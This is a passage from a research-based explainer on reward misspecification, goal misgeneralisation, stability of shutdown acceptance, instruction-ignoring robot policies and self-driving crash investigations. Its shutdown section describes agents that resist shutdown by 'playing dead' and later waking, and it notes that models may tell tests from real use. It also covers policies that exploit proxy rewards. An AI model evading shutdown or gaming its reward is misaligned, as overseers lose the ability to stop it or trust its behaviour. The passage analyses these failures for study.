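On the ramp, the two factors are about 0.316 and 31.6, and their product is 10, so the limit can be reached exactly. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) proves a bound with the same two quantities for systems trained on human feedback. The bound gives no guarantee if the policy reaches situations that are missing from the data, since *w* is then infinite. Keeping policies close to a baseline keeps *w* small, which helps explain why Laidlaw and colleagues could prevent failures that way.

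A small-looking error can also do great damage if it rewards a step towards the goal as though it were the goal. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the goal gives a large reward *M*, but the system must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy reward is correct everywhere except at one intermediate state, where it gives *M*/20. If *M* = 100 and each round trip takes 1,000 steps, reaching the goal repeatedly yields an average reward of 0.1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state yields 5. The policy that maximises the proxy therefore never goes on to the goal. Popov and colleagues saw something similar when their simulated arm held a brick without ever stacking it.

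### A correct reward in an inaccurate simulator

A policy can also fail because the simulator mispredicts how the world responds to the policy's actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts Skalse and colleagues' definition to this case by keeping the reward fixed and comparing the simulator with reality. A simulator is *exploitable* if some policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in reality.

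The result is much the same as for rewards. If the set of policies allows small changes, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does, or unless the simulator or reality gives them all the same score. The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the score in the simulator and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after that change are a misranked pair. If no policy has such a change, the two rankings must be identical. Unlike with rewards, limiting the system to a finite list of policies does not guarantee that a useful, unexploitable simulator exists.

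Since some misranking is almost inevitable, engineers need to know how large it can be. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next situation, for any situation and action. Let each step pay between 0 and 1, and let γ be the discount, so that a policy in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The simulator and reality cannot disagree about a pair by more than ε points each as long as

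1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With a simulator error of 1% and a tolerance of one point, the right-hand side is ½(2 + √400) = 11 steps. For traffic signals that update every five seconds, 11 steps is less than a minute. To look 100 steps ahead with the same simulator, an engineer would have to tolerate disagreements of about 50 points, half the highest possible total.

Looking less far ahead also has a drawback. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues used a discount of 0.8, which corresponds to looking only five steps ahead, so leaving one car at a red light for ever carried little penalty.

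### A correct objective and the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* provides a formal setting for cases like CoinRun, where the reward is correct and the simulator is accurate. It defines two classes of situation, where a situation might be a game level. In a non-distinguishing situation, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended objective. In a distinguishing situation, some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than a constant *C* below the best possible score on the intended objective, with scores running from 0 to 1. Situations where the proxy does only slight harm fall into neither class.

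Distinguishing situations make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment, and non-distinguishing ones make up the rest. Training rarely finds the best policy, so the setting allows it to stop at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that if α ≤ ε, some policy passes training, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, and falls more than β*C* short of the best deployment score.

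The proof adds up the losses of a policy that always pursues the proxy. In training, the policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing situations and at most 1 in each distinguishing situation, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than *C* in a share β of situations, so its average loss is more than β*C*.

Suppose α and ε are both 0.01, β is 1 and *C* is 0.8. Let the best policy score 1 everywhere, and let the proxy policy score 0.19 in distinguishing situations.

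| Policy | Average in training | Average in deployment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pursues the intended objective | 1 | 1 |
| Pursues the proxy | 0.9919 | 0.19 |

The proxy policy falls short by 0.0081 in training, which is within the tolerance, and by 0.81 in deployment. If only half of the situations in deployment were distinguishing, it would still fall short by about 0.4.

Including more distinguishing situations in training would make this policy fail. A policy that loses more than *C* in each distinguishing situation loses more than α*C* on average, so with these numbers a share of 1.25% is enough. But another policy could get a perfect training score by pursuing the intended objective in the distinguishing situations included in training and the proxy everywhere else. The theorem allows this because it assumes a policy can behave in any way in each situation, whereas a neural network usually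 treats similar situations alike.

The result therefore proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but not how likely it is. The share of distinguishing situations that real agents need also varies. A 2% share helped a lot in CoinRun, but in a similar study of mice and cheese, agents still went wrong until the share reached about 10%.

The setting also assumes that the reward stays correct in rare situations, where designers are most likely to have made a mistake. Under the same assumption, a second theorem is that training to minimise the worst-case regret would rule out this failure if the training worked perfectly.

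### Which goal training favours

When several goals fit the training data, most of these theorems give no reason to expect one of them over another. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, developed a theory that does. They study an idealised learner that considers every possible setting of a network at once and gradually shifts its weight towards settings with low regret. Leaving out smaller terms, after *n* rounds of experience it favours the type of policy with the lowest value of

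*n* × regret + λ × log *n*,

where λ measures complexity. Roughly, λ is low when many nearby settings of the network do about equally well.

Suppose a "go to the corner" policy has a regret of 0.05 and a λ of 10, and a "go to the cheese" policy has no regret and a λ of 50. The learner selects the corner policy until *n* reaches about 7,100, when that policy's total regret outweighs its simplicity. If mazes that separate the corner from the cheese were ten times rarer, the corner policy's regret would be 0.005, and the learner would switch at about 91,000. An engineer who stopped training before the switch would get the corner policy, even though longer training would have replaced it.

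Elliott and colleagues tested the theory by training an agent to reach cheese in a small maze. In about a third of the games, the cheese was in the top-left corner. In the other games, it was equally likely to be anywhere in the maze. At first the agent moved up and left at random. It then headed reliably for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. At each change, its regret dropped sharply and its estimated complexity rose, as the theory predicts.

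*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about networks that classify data. Which features a network relies on depends on how simple each feature is, how predictive it is, and how much data the network has.

These theories give a reason to expect simple proxies early in training. Engineers can't yet use them to predict which proxy a large network will learn, because measuring complexity requires a trained network or at least a good guess about what it might learn. Brown and Young's model of their maze agents represents preferences by a few hidden quantities and simulates how training would change those quantities to increase the reward, but it too must be fitted to trained agents.

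### When acceptance of shutdown carries over

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, looked for conditions under which good behaviour persists when the environment changes. They studied one behaviour, not resisting shutdown, because a system must stay switched on to seek power in almost any form. Their model has a set of safe states, such as "switched off", that the system cannot leave. An environment is (*N*, ε)-safe if every policy that scores within ε of the best reaches a safe state in at most *N* steps on average.

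To compare environments, they first define a distance between individual states. Two states are close if every action brings a similar reward in both and leads to similar states afterwards:

*d*(*s*, *t*) = max over actions of [*c*₁ × difference in reward + *c*₂ × distance between the next states].

The weights *c*₁ and *c*₂ add up to 1. Because the next state may be random, the last term is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution of next states into the other. The definition is recursive, since the distance between two states depends on the distances between the states that follow them, but it has a unique solution. For example, if *c*₁ is 0.1 and two states differ by 0.1 in reward but lead to the same next state, they are 0.01 apart. Two environments are close if every state in either one has a close counterpart in the other.

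Gunter and colleagues proved that every (*N*, ε)-safe environment has some margin δ such that any environment within δ of it is (*N* + 1, ε/2)-safe, provided that no unsafe state in the new environment lies within √δ of a safe one. So a small enough change delays shutdown by at most one step on average, at least for policies close enough to the best.

The proviso rules out "playing dead". Suppose that, in the new environment, every route to shutdown leads instead to a state in which the system is inactive but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of waking at each step. With a discount of 0.9, *c*₁ = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, this state can be less than 0.01 away from true shutdown. The two environments would then pass a margin of 0.01, yet the system never shuts down, and it wakes after about 1,000 steps on average. The proviso excludes this case because the inactive state is well within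 √0.01 = 0.1 of true shutdown. Researchers have seen similar behaviour in evolved digital organisms.

Another of their theorems concerns a fixed policy, such as a finished language model, which need not be close to optimal. The states are the model's internal numerical representations of its input and facts about the world that the model cannot see. The theorem limits how fast the chance of eventual shutdown can fall as those representations and the probabilities of moving between states change. For small changes and a single safe state, the chance falls by less than *x*(1 + *x*) times the size of the change, where *x* = 1/(1 − λ) and λ is roughly the chance that a running system is still running one step later. If λ is 0.9, the multiplier is 110, and a change of 0.0001 lowers the chance of shutdown by about one percentage point at most. If λ is 0.99, the multiplier is 10,100, and the limit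 is too loose to rule out the same change removing the chance entirely. The guarantee is therefore weakest for systems that run for a long time, which are often the ones people most need to be able to stop.

Both theorems use a weak notion of safety, which requires only that the system eventually shuts down. A system with a one-in-a-million chance of shutting down at each step meets this requirement, and so does one that resists shutdown for a week before stopping. The margins may also be too small to cover any realistic change.

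The theorem about near-best policies does not protect against goal misgeneralisation either, because it assumes the system still scores well on a known reward in the new environment. The CoinRun agent did not score well once the coin had moved. The theorem about fixed policies avoids that assumption, but Gunter and colleagues expect its guarantee to weaken as language models improve. A more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so its internal representations of the two will be further apart. Engineers can at least measure that distance directly, and a large distance would warn them that test results may not carry over.

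## Tests of trained robots when the scene changes

Many robots learn from demonstrations instead of rewards, a method called *imitation learning*. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. Engineers then train a neural network to predict those movements from the images. The training objective is to match the demonstrator, and engineers hope that a robot that does so will also complete the task.

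### A car that waits for its own brake light

A network can predict an action from something that accompanies it but does not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. The first network's input shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so the light predicts braking very well, and the network learns to brake when the light is on. Once the network is driving, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The second network's input leaves out the dashboard, so it has to rely on the road, and it drives well.

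Researchers call this *causal confusion*. De Haan and colleagues reproduced it by printing the player's previous action on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, a network that was given the previous action predicted unseen recordings better than an ordinary network but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment in a realistic video game, in which a network that was given the car's recent path predicted the recordings better than one that wasn't, but needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions. A test on recordings can therefore favour the worse policy, because the expert, not the policy, chose the actions in them.

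The proposed fix is to train one network to work with any subset of its inputs hidden, then search for the best subset to hide. The search requires more than the original recordings, because it involves either asking the expert what to do where the candidate policies disagree most, or running the candidates and comparing their rewards.

The term *causal confusion* now covers several related failures. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that repeat their previous action. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) adds cars that stay stopped because they were already stopped, and robots that ignore their instructions. Each failure has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another.

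### Five objects on a table

Robots that ignore instructions are usually *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. Engineers start with a vision-language model already trained on large collections of images and text. They adapt it to output movements directly, or attach a second network, the *action module*, to do so, and then train the result on demonstrations. Because the instruction states the intended goal, it is fairly easy to see when such a robot has pursued a different one.

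*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) tested this with a simulated arm and five objects: an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker. Each instruction was "grasp the" followed by an object's name. In the easiest setting, each object stayed within its own 4 by 6 centimetre region. The regions then grew in two steps, and in the hardest setting any object could be anywhere on a 35 by 50 centimetre surface. The researchers retrained the policies for each setting and ran 100 trials.

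They recorded whether the robot was holding the correct object at the end of the trial, whether it grasped any object at any point, and whether its hand ended within 5 centimetres of the correct object. The table gives the results for SmolVLA, a small model with 450 million parameters.

| Placement | Right object grasped | Any object grasped | Right object reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small regions | 90% | 98% | 100% |
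| Medium regions | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Large regions | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere | 2% | 12% | 4% |

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies keep their grasping skill but increasingly fail to choose the instructed object. The results table only partly supports this. With medium and large regions, the hand nearly always reached the right object but often failed to grasp it, which is a loss of skill. When objects could be anywhere, the robot failed at both grasping and choosing. It grasped something in only 12 trials and ended up with the right object in two of those, about what random choice among five would give. Even with only one object present, and so no choice to make, SmolVLA succeeded in only 15% of trials.

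More demonstrations helped SmolVLA a little with medium and large regions, where its success rate rose to 42% and 48%. They did not help when objects could be anywhere. There, its success rate was 2% after 10,000 demonstrations and 1% after 100,000. In that hardest setting, the success rate of π0.5, a larger model with 3.6 billion parameters, rose from 4% to 6%.

Another of their experiments is better evidence of a wrong goal. They went back to small regions and let each object appear in three of the five regions during training. They then tested SmolVLA with each object in the two regions where it had never seen that object.

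| Object and region | Right object grasped | Any object grasped | Right object reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paired in training | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Never paired in training | 0% | 31% | 2% |

Some skill was lost here too, since grasps of any kind fell by nearly half. But the robot still grasped something in 31 trials and never ended up with the right object, whereas random choice would have given about six successes. It most likely went to the places where the named object used to be and took what it found there, much as the CoinRun agent ran to where the coin had always been. In familiar pairings the robot always reached the right object, so it had learned to combine the word with the layout, but what it learned didn't carry over to new combinations.

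### Why ignoring the instruction costs so little

In that experiment, any of five instructions could go with the same scene. But in many robot datasets, each scene goes with only one task, so the images alone nearly reveal the instruction. Xu, Zhu and colleagues worked out how this affects training in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025).

Let *v* be the image, ℓ the instruction and *a* the action. The entropy *H*(ℓ | *v*) measures how uncertain the instruction remains to someone who has seen the image. It is zero if the image settles the instruction completely. The best possible training loss is *H*(*a* | *v*, ℓ) for a policy that uses both, and *H*(*a* | *v*) for one that uses only the image. The difference is the cost of ignoring language, and a standard identity gives

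*H*(*a* | *v*) − *H*(*a* | *v*, ℓ) = *H*(ℓ | *v*) − *H*(ℓ | *v*, *a*) ≤ *H*(ℓ | *v*).

So a policy that ignores the instruction loses at most as much as the uncertainty about the instruction. Suppose a scene shows a bowl, a stove and a drawer, and in 99% of the demonstrations the bowl goes on the stove. The uncertainty is then

0.99 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.01 × log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits.

A robot that always puts the bowl on the stove incurs a penalty of at most 0.08 bits in training, but it fails every time someone asks for the drawer. If half of the demonstrations used the drawer, the penalty for ignoring the instruction could be as much as one bit, and the training pressure to correct this behaviour would be much stronger.

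This shows only that a policy can ignore language and lose little performance. Xu and colleagues argue that training will tend to produce such a policy because using only images is simpler. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such a policy can perform by training one version of a model with instructions and another without. The tests used RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and LIBERO, a widely used benchmark with four groups of simulated tasks.

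| Tasks | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboCasa | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

LIBERO Goal is the only suite that pairs the same scene with several tasks, and the only one where the instructions made a large difference. The 97.4% result also shows that a model can learn to follow familiar instructions when the training data require it.

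A model trained with instructions might still use them even when it doesn't need them. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Vision Overrides Language* by removing the instruction from trained models at test time. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97% to 69% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 97% to 52% for π0.5, and from 94% to 18.5% for an earlier model, π0. All three had learned to act on the images alone to some extent, but π0 much less than the others.

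### Asking for something else

Fang and colleagues then gave the models new instructions in familiar scenes. Each new task was possible, but the models had seen few or no demonstrations of it in that scene.

| Model | Did the instructed task | Did the old training task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

This is clearer evidence of goal misgeneralisation than the five-object test, because the robots competently completed a whole task they had not been asked to do. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires the robot to be capable of the instructed task. To check part of this, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the old task needed. On one group of tasks, π0.5's success at the new instruction rose from 24% to 54%. So in many of its earlier failures, it had the skill but the old object's presence interfered. In the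 46% of trials that still failed, it may have lacked the skill.

A real robot shows the same tendency when the requested object is missing. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 demonstrations to train four models to put groceries in a bin. They then put one item on the table, such as ketchup, and asked for another, such as mustard, so the robot should have picked up nothing. They tested three of the models on every pairing of four items, and the rate of picking up the wrong item was often above 75%. In a separate test of all four models, with 100 trials each, π0.5 left the item alone about 40% of the time and the others only 10–15%.

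This is unsurprising given the training data. Every demonstration showed a single item beside the bin, and the instruction always named that item. The rule "pick up whatever is there" therefore fit every demonstration, and no demonstration showed a robot declining to act. All four models succeeded at least 80% of the time when the right item stood alone, but their success rates fell below 10% as Vo and colleagues added more items.

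### Stress tests of a standard benchmark

Models often score above 90% on the LIBERO benchmark, but *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that its test tasks are the training tasks with objects moved by barely visible amounts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. Scores that had been above 90% mostly fell to zero or close to it when positions or tasks changed. The best result they highlight for changed positions was 38%, by π0.5 on one group of tasks.

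Zhou and colleagues also watched individual trials in which a robot was told to put salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the robot took the soup. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it fetched the dressing as usual. When they removed the dressing, it closed its hand on the air where the bottle normally stood. Taking the soup could count as pursuing a wrong goal, but grasping at air looks more like replaying a memorised movement, so the same model can show both kinds of failure.

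Their results also suggest caution about tests that only reword an instruction. A robot that ignores language will pass such a test easily, because it does the same thing whatever the wording.

This matters for *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), another extension of the benchmark. According to *LoopVLA* (2026), it varies the object layout, camera viewpoint, robot's starting position, instruction, lighting, background and sensor noise. Scores on it have risen quickly. The table compares OpenVLA and its improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, with a recent policy from *ΔWAM* (2026).

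| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | ΔWAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot's starting position | 3.5% | 31.9% | 96.2% |
| Instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% | 91.2% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| Average over all seven | 15.6% | 69.6% | 87.8% |

π0.5 was only 2.1 points behind ΔWAM on the average. *ΔWAM* reports that new viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain unsolved. Robots have clearly become better at coping with changes in how a familiar task looks. They still do much worse when someone asks for a different task in a familiar scene, as later results on LIBERO-PRO confirm.

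### Repairs tested in simulation

One approach makes the misleading visual cue harder for a model to use. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained models on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from a different camera angle, and then swapped the angles. A model that had learned to tell the tasks apart by camera angle would then do the wrong task.

Their method, *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the model's internal representation of the image. Training improves the classifier but also changes the representation to make the classifier fail. Some of the cue remains, since a new classifier trained afterwards could still recover the task. But the representation keeps shifting during training, so the instruction is a more reliable guide to the task. The table shows averages over three training runs, before and after scrubbing.

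| Model | Did the task matching the angle | Success, angles swapped | Success, familiar angles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

The method failed in one of the three runs with π0.5, where the policy still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time. SmolVLA had the same training data as the other models but never did the wrong task. It mostly failed to do either task, which looks like lost skill. So the data alone do not determine whether a model takes a shortcut. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced only SmolVLA's vision-language model with an older version, the policy followed the camera angle 45% of the time.

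This method requires some knowledge of the problem. The engineer needs task labels and has to choose how strongly to scrub. Gerigk and colleagues chose the strength partly by checking success with the cues swapped, which required knowing in advance which cue to test. They also tried only two tasks at a time.

Another repair leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its output. Fang and colleagues compute one movement from the image and instruction, and another from the image alone. The difference is the effect of the instruction, which they then exaggerate:

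movement = image only + ω × (image and instruction − image only).

Suppose a robot would move its arm 10 centimetres left, towards the old object, if it had only the image, and 4 centimetres left if it also had the instruction. With ω = 1.5, the value used for π0.5, the arm moves 1 centimetre left. With ω = 3, the value used for OpenVLA-OFT, it moves 8 centimetres right. If ω is too large, the movements become inaccurate.

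With a separately trained image-only model, this method raised π0.5's success on new instructions from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced how often it did the old task from 60.9% of trials to 36.2%. The robot still did the old task more often than the requested one. Fang and colleagues note that the method cannot give the robot a skill it lacks.

Lian and colleagues make a similar comparison during training. Their method, LangForce, rewards the model when its representation of the action helps predict the instruction better than the image alone. In unfamiliar scenes, this raised the average success rate on four simulated tasks from 55.2% to 66.5%.

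Another way to stop a robot ignoring language is to change the order of training. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first train the action module on images and movements without instructions, while keeping the vision-language model fixed. They then add the instructions and train everything together. They argue that an untrained action module learns the visual shortcut even when instructions are included, and damages the vision-language model's grasp of language in the process. If the module can already produce movements, the later training can focus on what the instruction adds.

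In a simulated pick-and-place test, this training order raised the success rate from 56% to 84% with unfamiliar objects and from 66% to 92% with unfamiliar containers. Both versions had the same design, so the gains probably came from the order. Xu and colleagues also compared several systems on LIBERO-PRO. The table shows their results, averaged over LIBERO-PRO's four groups of tasks.

| System | Objects swap places | Instruction names another object | Overall |
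| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% | 11% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% | 14% |
| APT | 27% | 28% | 27% |

LangForce did better than π0.5 when the instruction changed but worse when objects moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relies so heavily on language that it neglects the image. APT did better than both on each kind of change but still failed in nearly three quarters of the trials.

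### Repairs tested on real robots

The same methods have also improved the performance of physical robot arms. Vo and colleagues added another method, a filter that uses a vision-language model to find the objects named in the instruction and hides everything else from the robot. The rows below come from different robots and tasks, so they don't show which method is best.

| Repair | Test | Without | With | Trials each |
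| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task scrubbing, SmolVLA | Cup colour and background swapped | 47.5% | 92.5% | 40 |
| Exaggerating the instruction, π0.5 | Four tasks with one demonstration each | 20% | 50% | 40 |
| LangForce | Picking the named vegetable | 59% | 81% | 120 |
| APT, compared with π0.5 | New objects, containers and surroundings | 40% | 70% | 40 |
| Object filter, π0 | Leaving the wrong item alone | 10–15% | about 95% | 100 |

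The improvements are large, but the tests are small and all take place on a tabletop. Gerigk and colleagues trained only one policy for each condition on the real robot, and they did not test π0.5 there. Scrubbing had been least reliable on that model in simulation. The two systems in the APT comparison differ in more than their order of training. Fang and colleagues report an average gain of 17 percentage points across all their real-robot tests, which is smaller than the gain on the four tasks in the table.

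The filter probably works when an object is missing because it leaves the robot nothing to grasp, so the robot doesn't have to learn to refuse. The filter depends on finding the right object in the image, and Vo and colleagues report errors when objects are close together or hide one another. In the basic version, each decision took 0.78 seconds, of which the robot policy took only 0.15.

A few extra demonstrations also helped. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of each main task and varied the number for four alternative tasks in the same scenes. With no demonstrations of the alternatives, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials. It succeeded in 8 with one demonstration of each alternative and in 22 with two. Exaggerating the instruction raised these figures to 8, 20 and 30. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting more scenes in which several tasks are possible, which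 they call the fundamental long-term solution, though collecting existing datasets again in this way would be expensive.

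## Investigations of self-driving cars on public roads

Self-driving cars have a fuller public record than most robots because they drive among the public and regulators can demand an explanation when something goes wrong. The cars that investigators have studied most closely used separate software components to detect and classify objects, predict where those objects would go, and plan the car's path. Engineers train some of these components on data and write others by hand as rules. To diagnose a failure, an investigator has to find out which component went wrong and whether it failed to meet its objective or met an objective that was itself flawed.

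Public records of these investigations often describe a car's hand-written rules and perception errors, but they rarely describe how its components were trained, so they can hardly ever show that a car learned the wrong goal.

### Tesla's rolling stops

In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars that were running a test version of its driver-assistance software, which steers and brakes while the driver stays ready to take over. Tesla's engineers had included a feature that let a car roll through a stop sign at up to 5.6 mph. According to Tesla's recall filing, the feature worked only at junctions where every road had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and only when the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the feature, and switched it off with a software update.

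The cars followed the rule exactly, so neither a perception error nor a wrongly learned goal caused the behaviour. Whether the rule was misspecified depends on whose intentions count, as it did for the insulin policy that reduced health risks at a higher cost. Tesla's engineers wanted the cars to roll through stop signs where the law required a full stop. The case is unusually easy to classify because the designers chose the behaviour and described it in writing.

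### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

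Uber's software assigned each object a likely goal based on its class. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded them whenever the object's class changed. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so it could predict their crossing only by tracking their movement while it continued to classify them as a pedestrian.

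It never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classified as | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
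| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the tracking history that showed she was steadily crossing the road. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds it was too late to do so.

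A second rule governed braking in emergencies, which Uber defined as situations that called for braking harder than 7 m/s², or for braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The software waited one second before braking while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

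In Tempe the delay lasted from 1.2 seconds before impact until 0.2 seconds before. The SUV slowed slightly during that time, but only for a planned right turn. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph.

This braking rule treats all collisions as equally bad. It allows hard braking to prevent a collision, but not to make one less severe. Counting the lift passengers who wait more than 60 seconds has the same defect, because it treats all waits over 60 seconds as equally bad.

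A rough calculation shows how much the rule mattered. The SUV covered about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds, starting at 19.3 metres per second. If it had braked at 7 m/s² throughout, its speed at impact would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second,

or about 18 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. Within that second limit, the SUV would still have hit her at about 35 mph. To make much difference at that late stage, Uber would have had to relax both the braking rule and the limit on build-up.

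The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

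The unstable classification was a perception failure, but the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and held back the brakes because it was designed to. The braking rule is therefore the best evidence of a flawed written objective in this case, although Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and inadequate risk assessment.

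Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, which shows that a dangerous rule can remain in place for a long time on familiar roads. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the software reclassified it, and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking could only make a collision less severe. Uber also made Volvo's emergency braking available again and put a second operator in each car.

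### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how the software then in use responded to a collision. The car either pulled out of traffic or stayed where it was, depending on what it had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The stated aim was to minimise "safety risks and other disruption".

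*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines several timelines from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The table lists the main events.

| Seconds from impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
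| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software sends commands to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It sets off again | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers another stop | Slowing |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | 0 |

Exponent's report, which Cruise (2024) released with parts blacked out, traces the second movement to two errors. The software had lost track of the woman's position and wrongly recorded a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it should have stopped, but its map had mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not treat the position as a place to stop. The software also failed to recognise her as a person, but this made no difference at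 this stage because it responded to a collision with any non-vehicle as it would to one with a pedestrian.

On this account, the car followed a reasonable rule after misjudging the facts, so the crash was mainly a failure of perception. Koopman thinks the rule was also at fault. The software had braked because something in the road might be a person, yet the car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected to it within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. If the rule had been to wait for remote staff after hitting anything unidentified, the car would have stayed still despite both errors.

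Koopman suspects that Cruise was under pressure because its stranded cars had been blocking traffic. No document shows that this pressure shaped the rule, but "other disruption" was part of the stated aim, and an objective that gives too much weight to clearing the road would produce this kind of haste. Waymo's response followed a safer order after one of its taxis struck a student in Santa Monica in January 2026. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called the emergency services before directing the car to the kerb. The student reported minor injuries.

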